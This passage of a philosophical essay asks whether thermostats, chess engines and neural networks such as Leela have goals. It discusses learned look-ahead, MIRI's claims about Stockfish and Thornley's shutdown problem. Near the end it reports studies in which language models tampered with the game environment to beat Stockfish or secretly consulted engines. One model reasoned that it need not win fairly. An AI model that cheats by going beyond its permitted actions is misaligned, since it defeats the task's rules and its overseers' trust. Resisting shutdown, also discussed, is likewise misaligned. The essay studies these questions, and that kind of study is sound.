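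Kenton and colleagues do not adopt such a rule, since they often count the creation process as part of the agent. But they acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the diagram includes. If the diagram leaves out a decision but includes its effects, the procedure labels those effects as decisions. This seems to happen with the thermostat. Suppose a diagram shows the thermostat's output but not the engineer's choice of wiring, and the experimenter reverses the heater before the design stage. The output then looks like a decision. If we add the engineer's choice as a separate variable, that choice becomes the decision, and the thermostat carries it out.

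The co-author in the online discussion said that the thermostat "inherits its agency" from the people who designed it. He compared it to a spinal reflex, which would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. He contrasted both with "proper agents" such as humans, who are agents in themselves and can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Leventov objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems and would find it strange to count a system together with the process that created it.

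Leventov's objection is a good one for a finished thermostat. The designers' goal explains why the thermostat suits its task, but it doesn't follow that the thermostat has that goal, any more than the rock has the plumber's. The creation process belongs inside the boundary when it is still running and can respond. A company that retrains a program every night on the previous day's results forms a system with that program, and the system may well adapt to a change that the program can't handle alone. A thermostat's designers usually know nothing about the room where it is installed, so someone who wants to predict how it will perform there should leave them outside the boundary.

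### Dretske on why the strip is connected to the furnace

The philosopher Fred Dretske also thought that a thermostat's purpose comes from its makers, but for a different reason. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he asked how the meaning of an internal state could help to explain what a system does. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate his account with a friend's house where a thermostat opens the garage door in warm weather. Heat bends the thermostat's bimetallic strip, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. Dretske calls the rise in temperature the triggering cause. It doesn't explain why the wires lead to the garage door rather than to the furnace or the doorbell. For that we need what he calls the structuring cause. The friend may have wired it that way to cool the house, to let the dog out on warm days, or as a joke.

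In an ordinary thermostat, the bend of the strip indicates the temperature, meaning that the two are strongly correlated. The engineer connected the strip to the furnace because of this correlation, so what the strip indicates helps explain the switching, but only through the engineer's knowledge and purposes. Dretske compares this with a rat that gets food for pressing a lever when a light is on. Something in the rat's brain indicates the light, and because pressing brings food only when the light is on, that state gradually comes to cause pressing without anyone having connected the two.

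Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's conditions for an action. The system must have an internal state correlated with some feature of its environment, and it must learn to produce a certain output in that state, partly because of the correlation. A thermostat has the correlated state but does not learn. Dennett objected that it is unclear why the connection between state and output has to come from learning rather than from design or evolution. One answer is that plants and thermostats would otherwise be agents, but Butlin finds this answer simple but unsatisfying. The reversed heater suggests a better answer, which is that a system that learned its rule from the consequences of its actions was able, at least once, to change the rule in response to them, while a designed system may never have had this ability.

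A system that learned in the past may no longer be able to adapt. If the rat lost its ability to learn but kept pressing the lever, it would still meet Dretske's conditions but fail the adaptation test. Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too weak for another reason. An image classifier learns to label pictures of pandas because its internal states correlate with pandas, yet it does not seem to pursue anything. Butlin would also require that a system produce outputs because of how they contribute to later success, which the self-tuning controller does in a small way. The adaptation test may also be too weak, since a classifier still in training would change its answers if someone swapped the labels for pandas and bears.

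Dretske's account supports the design-intent verdict that an ordinary thermostat is a tool. Its makers built it to hold whatever temperature the owner chooses, and the structuring cause of its behavior is that they wired it for that purpose. The self-tuning controller is also a tool by design intent, because its makers built it to control room temperature. By Dretske's standard, however, its reasons might be partly its own, because the engineer decided that a cold room needs warming, but the controller learned from experience which switch position would warm it.

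Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objects to relying on history in this way. If you became convinced that someone, perhaps yourself, had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still explain what he did by his reasons, although he had had no time to acquire a history of learning. The same objection applies to the design-intent test. If an accident in a scrapyard produced an exact copy of the self-tuning controller, the copy would respond to a reversed heater just as the original does. The test classifies the original as a tool but does not classify the copy, which has no makers. The objection doesn't support counting the ordinary thermostat as an agent, since an accidental copy of it would also go on cooling the room if its heater were reversed.

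## Does a chess engine have a goal because it searches ahead?

Before each move, a chess engine searches through possible continuations and compares the positions they reach, whereas a thermostat stores a target temperature but never compares possible actions. Many versions of the mechanistic test treat the engine's kind of search as the mark of an agent.

### How an engine chooses a move

The basic method, minimax, assumes that each side will make the move that is best for it. Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The engine works out the four positions that could result and scores each in pawns from White's point of view.

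| White's move | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −5 | −5 |
| B | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Move A wins a knight if Black replies badly and loses a rook if Black replies well. Black will presumably reply well, so A is worth −5 and B is worth 0, and the engine plays B. In a deeper tree, it repeats this calculation from the bottom up, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is. Games rarely end within the part of the tree the engine can examine, so it also needs an evaluation function, which is a formula or neural network that estimates how good a position is.

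The engine can often reach the same answer by evaluating fewer positions. If it examines B first, it finds that White can get at least 0. If it then finds that one reply to A leads to −5, it can skip A's other reply, because A can't be worth more than −5 and is therefore worse than B. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves one position out of four here and far more in a large tree. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, uses it (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, 2025).

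DeepMind's AlphaZero uses a different method, Monte Carlo tree search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) outlines how it works in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design. Leela's neural network has two outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a probability before any search, and the value head predicts the result of the game from a given position. The search repeatedly follows a line of moves down the tree, favoring moves with a high probability or good results so far, until it reaches a new position. The value head scores that position, and the score counts toward every move on the way to it. When the search ends, the engine plays the move that began the most lines.

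Someone applying a mechanistic test can find all the usual parts in such an engine. The goal is in the rule that scores a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. The evaluation function or value head estimates that score before the game ends. The world model is the code that generates legal moves and the resulting positions, together with an assumption about how the opponent will reply. This is also the "outcome model" that Miehling and colleagues require. The search compares the results.

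The engine, however, searches as thoroughly for Black's best moves as for White's. In the small tree, it finds the reply that wins White's rook, which is what Black would want. We therefore can't tell from the search alone whose goal the engine has. White's goal stands out only because the engine outputs a move for White. If someone uses the same program to analyze a finished game, it will look for the best move for each side in turn. The engine's goal is a setting that its user can change, as a thermostat's is.

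### Selection and control

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, divides optimizers into two groups in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each and outputs the best one. Trying an option does not make later options worse, so only the final output matters. A control process has one try. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which cannot fly ten paths and keep the best. Every turn affects where it will end up and which turns it can still make.

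This difference affects how to measure success. An observer can compare a selection process's choice with an option picked at random from the same list. A missile has no such list, so the observer has to decide what else it might have done. If no part of the missile represents a target, the observer also has to infer what it was aiming at.

A thermostat is only a controller. A guided missile is also a controller, though it may use a simple model of the world to track its target. Demski supposes, without being sure about real missiles, that it steers by fixed formulas and does not compare routes. A chess program is both a controller and a selector. It is a controller during the game, because it can't take back a move and each move changes what is possible later. It is a selector between moves, because it can try a move in its model, reject it and try another without affecting the board. Demski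 adds that a good search algorithm must itself be a controller, since examining an option takes time and the algorithm must choose well what to examine next. Monte Carlo tree search fits this description because it mostly examines the lines that look promising so far.

Demski was responding to a narrower definition from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, so it is not an optimizer, although the people who designed it were optimizing. Thermostats and Demski's missile are not optimizers under this definition either, but chess engines are. The paper stresses that the definition concerns internal structure, so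 a record of an engine's games is not enough to show that the engine meets it.

Demski agrees that a controller with a search inside it is clearly agent-like, but he thinks systems become agent-like before this stage. Plants, for example, have no obvious stored target but achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings. He does not say where the line should be, and ends by admitting that he is still somewhat confused about the distinction.

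The narrow definition makes sense for Hubinger and colleagues' concern, AI systems that pursue the wrong objective. Demski accepts that a system without search could go badly wrong, but not by planning a betrayal. As a general test of agency, though, the definition requires a system to choose well by searching. Anyone who adopts it has to decide how to treat systems that choose equally well by other means, as several chess programs now do.

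### Strong play without a search

The simplest way to build such a system is to remove the search from an engine that uses it. The policy network of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo plays at a high level just by outputting a move for each position. Orseau and colleagues explain that the intentional stance suits this network because a mechanical description would be mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while the goal of winning at Go takes only a few words to state.

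Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far this approach could go in chess. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion scores. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the scores. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

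Ruoss and colleagues also compared several engines with and without search. The ratings below come from their own tournament, so they can't be compared with ratings from games against humans.

| System | Searches during play? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
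| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search raises Leela's rating by 566 points, and by the Elo formula the version with search would score about 96% against the version without it. But the networks without search are still very strong, so anyone who calls the full engine an agent because of how well it pursues a win will find it hard to deny that the network alone is an agent too.

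These networks learned from the results of earlier searches. Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs on scores that Stockfish produced by searching, and *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which presents a rival network, describes their work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. Leela's policy head likewise learned to predict which moves a tree search would try most often. Both networks search if the process that created them counts as part of the system. Otherwise, we need to look at what happens inside them when they choose a move.

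The network of Ruoss and colleagues may not even be "searchless". Their program gives the network each legal move in turn and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. This seems to meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, read literally, because the program searches through about 30 possible outputs for the one that scores best on an explicit measure. The definition sets no minimum depth, though few people would want it to be satisfied so easily. Mészáros and colleagues trained a network of the same size that avoids this step by assigning a probability to every move at once.

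That second network also allows a rough estimate of what a behavioral test would find. In ordinary test positions, it picked Stockfish's first choice 56.3% of the time. Suppose an observer assumes the network is trying to win and uses Stockfish's choice as a stand-in for the best move. With 30 legal moves and the errors spread evenly over the other 29, the observer needs about 3.1 bits of correction per move, compared with 4.9 for someone guessing at random. A second observer who writes out all 270 million parameters at 16 bits each predicts every move exactly, but starts with a description 4.3 billion bits long.

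The goal is therefore the shorter description for about the first 1.4 billion moves, far more than anyone will watch. After that, the parameters are shorter, because they predict both the network's good moves and its mistakes. A better account of the mistakes would delay this change, but only a perfect one would prevent it. (The comparison leaves out devices that simply run a search program, the kind of case for which Orseau and colleagues suggested counting computing time.) For any realistic observer, the behavioral test therefore classifies the network as an agent, and does so much more firmly than it excludes the thermostat.

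### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

A network that only outputs a move might still work out future moves internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela's policy network with the tree search switched off. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal values, or activations, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can study one square at a time.

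One study tested Leela's network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker network does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move, even though no piece moves there until White's next turn.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered the strong network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They ran the strong network on both versions and copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original run. In layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Copying those for the most influential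 of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle reduced the odds enough, on average, to lower a 50% probability to about 37%.

They also found a component in a later layer that often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind in the network, cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier that they trained on the activations identified the third move 92% of the time, but only 15% of the time on an untrained copy of the network, so its accuracy depended on what the network had learned in training.

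These results are good evidence that the network uses future moves to choose the present one, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play, which they say one might call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles in which the network gave roughly equal probability to two good lines. Interfering with the square where the third move of one line would land often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it compared the two. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the seventh was faint and seemed close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

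In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a newer Leela network's computation into thousands of simpler features, such as one that marks squares an enemy rook defends. For each position, they listed the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two lists shared only 7% of their combined features, and 1.6% when the network strongly favored one move. The network thus seems to assess candidate moves along largely separate paths. This fits Cruz's result, but a network could also assess moves separately without looking ahead.

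In one position from the study, White could give checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher, at 35.8%. When Lin and colleagues switched off a feature that detects White's pawn on g2, which has no bearing on the checkmate, the checkmate's probability rose to 90.6%. An ordinary search, even one move deep, would have found the checkmate with or without the pawn.

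### Does learned look-ahead count as search?

Sandmann and colleagues provide the best evidence on how look-ahead relates to the network's final move. They determined which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the last. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier experiments on them. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Future moves influenced the output, and a classifier could identify the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

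The winning move in a forgotten puzzle usually involved a sacrifice, and the network tended to replace it with a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favored safe play, which is sensible in most positions. To test this, they shifted the activations after layer 13 in a direction that gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with this change solved 519 that it had missed before and missed 129 that it had solved.

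Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a set of options, an explicit objective and a search for options that score well on that objective. Leela's policy network seems to have a set of options, since it assesses several moves and some of what would follow them. But nobody has found a step at which it scores the position at the end of each line of play and picks the line with the best score. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head gives the player a better chance after the correct move than after the move the policy head ranks highest. A program that ran the value head on both positions and compared the results would have chosen correctly in those puzzles, but the policy network does not do this.

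The network's look-ahead is also fixed, because it has 15 layers and uses each one once. A tree search can continue for as long as there is time, and Sandmann and colleagues found that the full engine solves forgotten puzzles when it has enough time.

Cruz could not determine whether the network plans or only does sophisticated pattern matching. The two may be hard to separate, because one component responds to the same pattern of moves whether it occurs at the start of a line or two moves later. This looks like a general method for following a line, but the network learned it as a pattern. Leela's policy network seems to look ahead and may compare lines, but the evidence does not yet show that it searches in the sense Hubinger and colleagues require. The full engine would therefore pass a mechanistic test that requires search, but it is still unclear whether the network would.

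### The program that brought its queen out early

Looking for parts inside a system has another difficulty, which Dennett illustrated with a chess program designer's complaint that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know because an opponent could expect to chase the queen around the board. But no part of the program contained an instruction or statement to that effect. The habit came from how its parts worked together.

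A chess engine could tend to bring its queen out early even if its programmer never wrote anything about doing so. Suppose its evaluation function rewards each piece for the number of squares it attacks. A queen attacks many squares once it leaves the back row, so moving it will often raise the score fastest in a short search, which will stop before it reaches the moves in which the opponent attacks the queen. Someone who read the code line by line might not predict this.

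A mechanistic test that counts only stored goals will miss tendencies like that of Dennett's chess program to bring its queen out early. Failing to find a stored goal is therefore weak evidence that a system has none. But the example doesn't show that a system can have a goal without representing any. Dennett's program presumably scored positions and searched for good ones, and bringing the queen out was a by-product. Crediting a thermostat or a plant with a goal therefore needs a further argument.

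A mechanistic test can also find a preference that no one explicitly wrote into the program. Sandmann and colleagues found a direction in the activations of Leela's network that corresponds to a preference for safe play, and they weakened the preference by shifting the activations. They do not claim to know exactly how the network implements it. They used measures of safety borrowed from an old version of Stockfish, so they needed some idea of what they were looking for. In Dennett's example, the designer's remark about the queen would have provided a similar starting point.

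### What happens when the rules change

To apply the adaptation test to an engine, suppose the organizers of a tournament ban the reply that wins a rook from White in the small tree, and someone updates the engine's list of legal moves. Only the other reply is left, so move A is now worth +3, and the engine switches from B to A without anyone telling it that A is better. If the organizers announced instead that a coin toss would decide every game, and someone entered this into the scoring, all moves would be worth the same. The engine would then have no basis for choosing among them, so it would also pass the second check, which the thermostat's dial failed.

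A frozen policy network receives only the position, which includes the pieces, whose turn it is and a few details such as castling rights. The ban changes none of these, so the network's output stays the same. This is easy to overlook because such networks are so sensitive to small differences in position. The network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* advances a pawn to trap a white rook when White has a pawn on b2, but not when that pawn is missing. The same policy produces both responses because the input differs.

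Mészáros and colleagues tested how well their frozen network plays unfamiliar kinds of chess. In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network played six-way tournaments against deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third in ordinary chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde, where it won 31 of its 250 games as White. It still made legal moves about 96% of the time in Horde. In artificial positions with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. The network could still apply what it had learned about how the pieces move in strange positions, but it lost much of its skill at choosing among legal moves.

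The drop in Chess960 depends partly on the opponents. On Lichess, where the network played both people and programs, its rating was almost the same in Chess960 (1571) as in ordinary chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on patterns and memorized openings, so the shuffled start hurts both sides, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games.

Engines that search also have limits. Standard Stockfish can't play Horde, because it plays for checkmate and White has no king for Black to attack. Mészáros and colleagues had to use Fairy-Stockfish, which has built-in support for such variants. These engines also don't learn the rules by playing. If a website changed how bishops move and nobody updated the engine, it would keep searching under the old rules, much as the thermostat keeps cooling the room after its heater reverses.

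The result of the adaptation test therefore depends on whether updating the engine's list of legal moves counts as telling it about a new rule or as redesigning it. In the first case, the engine passes because it works out the consequences without further help. In the second, the engine fails, and only the engine and its programmers together pass. The first description seems right for a program that reads the rules from a file, and the second for one whose programmers have to rewrite it. Either way, the search turns a single corrected fact about the rules into a new choice of move in every position where it matters. The frozen network cannot do this, so its developers would have to train it again on games played under the new rules to get the same result.

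## Does it matter that a chess engine can act only on the board?

A chess engine can search for the best reply to any legal move, but it can't do anything outside the game. If an opponent sweeps the pieces onto the floor, the engine does nothing. People who agree about how engines work still disagree about whether this limit shows that an engine doesn't want to win.

### What it takes to want a win

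Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the charity that Karnofsky criticized under its earlier name. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. This usage implies nothing about the system's feelings or internal workings. Soares borrows an example from Yudkowsky. We might start to talk about a blender's goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, though nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples.

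Soares briefly applies this definition to chess. An engine that wins whatever its opponent plays is steering the board toward checkmate, as though checkmate were its goal. If the only obstacles are the opponent's moves, engines easily meet the definition. An opponent with about 30 legal replies each turn can choose among roughly 27,000 sequences of three replies, and a strong engine will beat most people whichever they choose.

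Critics also count obstacles that the engine would do nothing about, such as the opponent swapping two pieces during the game, refusing to make the engine's moves on the board, or cutting the power. The blender example supports the critics, since the imaginary blender plugs itself in and no engine does that.

The critics' objection is a problem for Soares whether or not a chess engine wants to win. If it does, knowing that it wants something in this sense does little to help us predict what it will do outside its task. If it doesn't, a system can plan far ahead without wanting anything, contrary to Soares's claim that succeeding at long tasks and behaving as if one wants things are more or less the same fact. His best reply is that wanting is a matter of degree. He expects more of it in systems that have to reach difficult outcomes in a large and surprising world, and a chess engine's world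 is small and has few surprises.

### The exchange about chess bots

The online post *Chess bots do not have goals* lists more things that an engine would do if it were trying to win. It would respond to an opponent's illegal moves by claiming victory or making illegal moves of its own. It would also seek out more games and bait weaker opponents into mistakes.

Baiting is different from the other two because it requires only legal moves. In the small tree from the last section, move A gains 3 pawns if Black replies badly and loses 5 if Black replies well, while move B gains 1 or 0 respectively. If Black replies badly with probability x, A is worth 3x − 5(1 − x) = 8x − 5 on average and B is worth x. A player who wanted to beat this particular opponent would choose A if x were above 5/7, or about 71%. A minimax engine plays B against any opponent. So even on the board, its goal is the best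 result against the best reply, which can differ from the best result against its actual opponent.

The post accepts that a chess bot optimizes winning, or something close to it, among valid moves, but argues that no simple goal describes the bot in the wider world. A scoring rule that gives a point for any win and one that gives a point only for a win by legal moves would agree in every training game, so training doesn't favor the first over the second. The post defines a goal by whether a system's behavior has a simple description. "Trying to win" describes the bot well on the board, but in the wider world it would predict many actions that the bot never takes.

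The author is right that "trying to win" fails as a description, but wrong that no simple goal would work. "Choosing the legal move with the best result against best play" is only a few words longer, and it predicts both the engine's good moves and its doing nothing when the board is on the floor. By the measure that Orseau and colleagues use, the extra words add a few bits, far fewer than the goal saves over a long game. The behaviors on the author's list therefore help to identify the engine's goal rather than show that it has none.

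A member of MIRI's staff replied in the comments that chess systems are safe because they have a very small action space, "not because they aren't pursuing goals". Someone could list every possible output of a chess engine in advance and check that none would kill everyone, but a general system has far too many possible outputs for anyone to do this.

The post's author answered that the narrowness of the training matters more than the number of possible outputs. A language model has an enormous number of possible outputs, but the author expects that training it to play chess well would not give it a desire to win, because nothing in that training would reward one. Another participant pointed out that AlphaGo has information only about the Go board and the possible moves, while language models learn a great deal about people and the world from text.

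### What MIRI says about Stockfish

The post's main target was MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the view that AI could cause human extinction. *The Problem* uses Stockfish as its example of goal-oriented behavior in an existing system. MIRI defines such behavior as persistently modifying the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome, and adds that this does not require human-like desires. In MIRI's view, Stockfish qualifies because it always plays to win, changes its plans when something interferes with them and anticipates future obstacles.

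MIRI also writes that "Nothing the other player does can cause Stockfish to drop this goal". This is true of the other player's moves, but a player who closes the program ends its pursuit of checkmate.

The MIRI staff member explained that Stockfish is only an existence proof, meant for people who think that AI will never outperform humans at a cognitive task or never pursue one aim over many steps. Chess alone is enough to refute both claims, so for this purpose it doesn't matter that Stockfish can't do anything else. MIRI does not claim that Stockfish wants anything outside chess.

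Later in the same section, however, MIRI argues that an AI will treat being shut down as an obstacle to its goal even if it has no instinct for self-preservation, because "it suffices that the AI be highly capable and goal-oriented at all". Stockfish is goal-oriented by MIRI's definition and plays chess better than any human, but it doesn't resist shutdown. The claim can be true only if "highly capable" means capable in the world at large, which includes knowing what a shutdown is. The chess example therefore doesn't support this part of MIRI's argument.

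### MuZero and the off switch

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley separates having goals from resisting shutdown. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero acts as if it wants to checkmate its opponent and as if it knows that rooks are more valuable than knights. Thornley is fairly confident that MuZero can't prevent people from shutting it down and doesn't know that they could. Whether it shuts down therefore depends only on what people want, not on what MuZero wants, if it wants anything. He contrasts it with an imaginary agent called Robot, which has a goal, knows about its off switch and may be able to disable it.

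Thornley uses three probabilities to describe the choice such an agent faces. If the agent leaves the shutdown button alone, it expects someone to press the button with probability g. Trying to prevent this lowers the probability to f, and trying to cause it raises the probability to h. He proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing. MuZero never faces this choice, because its calculations don't connect any move with a change in the chance of a shutdown.

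In Thornley's framework, the probabilities are the agent's own estimates, which can differ from the real ones. Suppose MuZero's operator closes the program at the end of every game. A move that prolongs the game by 50 turns would then keep MuZero running longer than a quick checkmate would. If MuZero knew this and preferred to keep running, it could delay shutdown using only legal moves. So its small action space only partly explains why MuZero doesn't resist shutdown. Another reason is that it has no information about the operator.

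### Goals within a domain

One way to settle the dispute is to treat every goal as relative to a domain, meaning a range of situations and obstacles. On this view, Stockfish pursues checkmate within legal chess and nothing outside it. This accepts the first half of the critics' dilemma but denies that it is a problem. An opponent can use the engine's goal to predict what it will do on the board, but we shouldn't expect that goal to predict what it will do elsewhere.

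However, this could make goals too easy to attribute, because almost anything succeeds in a narrow enough domain. The rock in the pipe reliably blocks every pipe of exactly its own width, and a clock that stopped at 3:15 is always right at 3:15.

Two conditions exclude such cases. First, we must choose the domain without looking at which situations the system handles well. The rules of chess meet this condition because they are much older than Stockfish, while "pipes of exactly this width" does not. Second, the domain must contain obstacles that require different responses. A chess engine has to answer different threats with different moves, whereas the rock and the clock always do the same thing.

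A thermostat is a borderline case. Rooms with a working heater are a reasonable domain, and an open window is a real obstacle. But the thermostat needs only one response, turning the heater on, to deal with an open window, a cold night or a missing roof tile. The second condition therefore counts against it for much the same reason that Bennett's unity condition did. The chess engine meets both conditions, so it still counts as having a goal.

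People's goals also have limits. Someone who wants to win a chess game usually doesn't want to do it by poisoning her opponent. But she knows she could use poison and rejects the idea, while poisoning is never among the options an engine evaluates. This difference isn't always visible in behavior. Suppose a woman in a locked room plays chess by mail and can send only her moves. If her opponent tears up the letters, she can do no more about it than an engine could. The difference may show if someone unlocks the door, since she could then go and complain.

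Giving a chess engine new ways to act is complicated because its list of legal moves is both its action space and its model of what actions do. Suppose a programmer adds "remove the opponent's queen" to this list, along with the resulting position. The search will probably choose this option on its next turn, since it leads to such good positions. But if the programmer only connects the computer to a robot arm that could take the queen, and leaves the list alone, the engine will never use the arm. The engine will pursue its goal in any situation that someone adds to its model, but it can't extend the model by itself.

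### The same program with and without a heater

A program's action space also depends on what people connect it to. A website could ask visitors for the temperature of a room and whether the heater is running, apply the thermostat's rule, and display "heater on" or "heater off". Most people would call this site a tool, even if they were inclined to call the thermostat an agent. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, would look more like an agent if someone connected it to a self-driving car, even though it would search for routes in the same way.

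If a visitor always does what the site recommends, the room's temperature rises and falls as it would with a thermostat. If the visitor ignores the site, the room gets cold and the site can't do anything about it. By Soares's definition, an uncooperative visitor is an obstacle that the site fails to overcome, but a thermostat can't overcome a cut wire either. The wire is usually more reliable than the visitor, so the thermostat controls the temperature better, but that difference comes from the installation, not the rule.

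Chess engines are often in the same position as the website. When the computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, a person sat at the board and made its moves. The machine only recommended moves, but the person had agreed to follow all of them. On Karnofsky's distinction, the same program can therefore be an agent in a match and a tool when a player uses it to analyze a finished game. The distinction is useful for identifying who makes the final decision, but not for predicting what the program would do with a larger action space.

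### Language models that play chess

Language models make it easier to study the effect of the action space, because the same model can play chess through different interfaces. *Game Arena* (2026), which compares language models at games, uses a narrow interface. On each turn, the model receives the current position and the moves so far, and must return one legal move. The software checks the move, and a model that has not given a legal move after four attempts loses the game. A model willing to tamper with the game would have no way to do so.

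In early 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behavior, gave seven language models a much wider interface. It asked them to win against Stockfish, which was far stronger than any of them, and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. TIME reported that some models tried to tamper with the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The newer o1 and o3-mini didn't try.

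Two other models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost never tried to cheat under the original instructions. According to *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, an article on Chess.com, they cheated in more than two-thirds of games after the researchers told them that Stockfish was exceptionally strong.

Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told TIME that the rates are approximate, because companies change their models without notice. The researchers left out early tests in which o1-preview tampered more often, since the rate later dropped. They also thought they had underestimated R1, because heavy demand limited its time to think.

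Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* notes that critics questioned the study's conclusions almost as soon as TIME's article appeared. One reason for caution is that the instructions were ambiguous. In one trial, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". The two scoring rules discussed earlier differ in exactly this way, but they score every legal move the same. A program that can only make legal moves therefore never has to choose between them, whereas o1-preview had to because it had access to the computer.

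In the same study, the language model o1-preview played against Stockfish. When o1-preview's tampering succeeded, Stockfish forfeited a game it would almost certainly have won, and did nothing to prevent this. Stockfish wins very reliably but responds only to moves. o1-preview responded to a wider range of obstacles, though it tried to tamper in fewer than half of its trials and rarely succeeded. Soares's definition includes both the range of obstacles a system responds to and how reliably it succeeds, so o1-preview ranks higher on the first measure and Stockfish on the second.

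### Cheating in newer models

Later tests allow comparisons between models with the same interface. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems cheat in ten kinds of task. In the board games, a model had to beat another model at chess or Go from a favorable position. The task implied that the model should play by itself, but it could find a way to get help from a game engine. With each company's own software, the share of games in which a model tried to cheat ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to 100% for Grok 4.7.

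That software, called a harness, passes instructions to the model and lets it use the computer. Phan and colleagues also tested six models in one general-purpose harness. The table shows how often each tried to cheat in the board games.

| Model | Company's own harness | Same harness for all |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 30.6% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.0% | 57.5% |
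| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50.0% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

With the same harness and opportunity to cheat, the models' cheating rates still ranged from about 14% to 100%, so the action space can't explain the differences between them. The harness also matters, since Muse Spark's rate nearly doubled in the shared harness, while Kimi K3's fell by more than half.

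Phan and colleagues replicated a 2026 chess test by Dean Valentine, not Palisade's study. Valentine's instructions asked models to beat the best chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues replaced that sentence with one asking models to demonstrate their chess ability with other players, cheating fell sharply. This suggests that some of what looks like determination to win at any cost comes from how models read the instructions. But that doesn't explain all of the cheating, because many models also cheated in CheatBench's own board games, where the instructions were clearer.

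### Action space, training and knowledge

The MIRI staff member attributed the engine's harmlessness to its small action space, the post's author to its narrow training, and the other participant to its lack of knowledge. The experiments with language models support all three explanations to some extent. A model that can return only legal moves can't tamper with anything else, so tampering requires a wider action space. But a wider action space isn't enough to cause tampering, since o1 and o3-mini had access to the computer and never tampered with the game.

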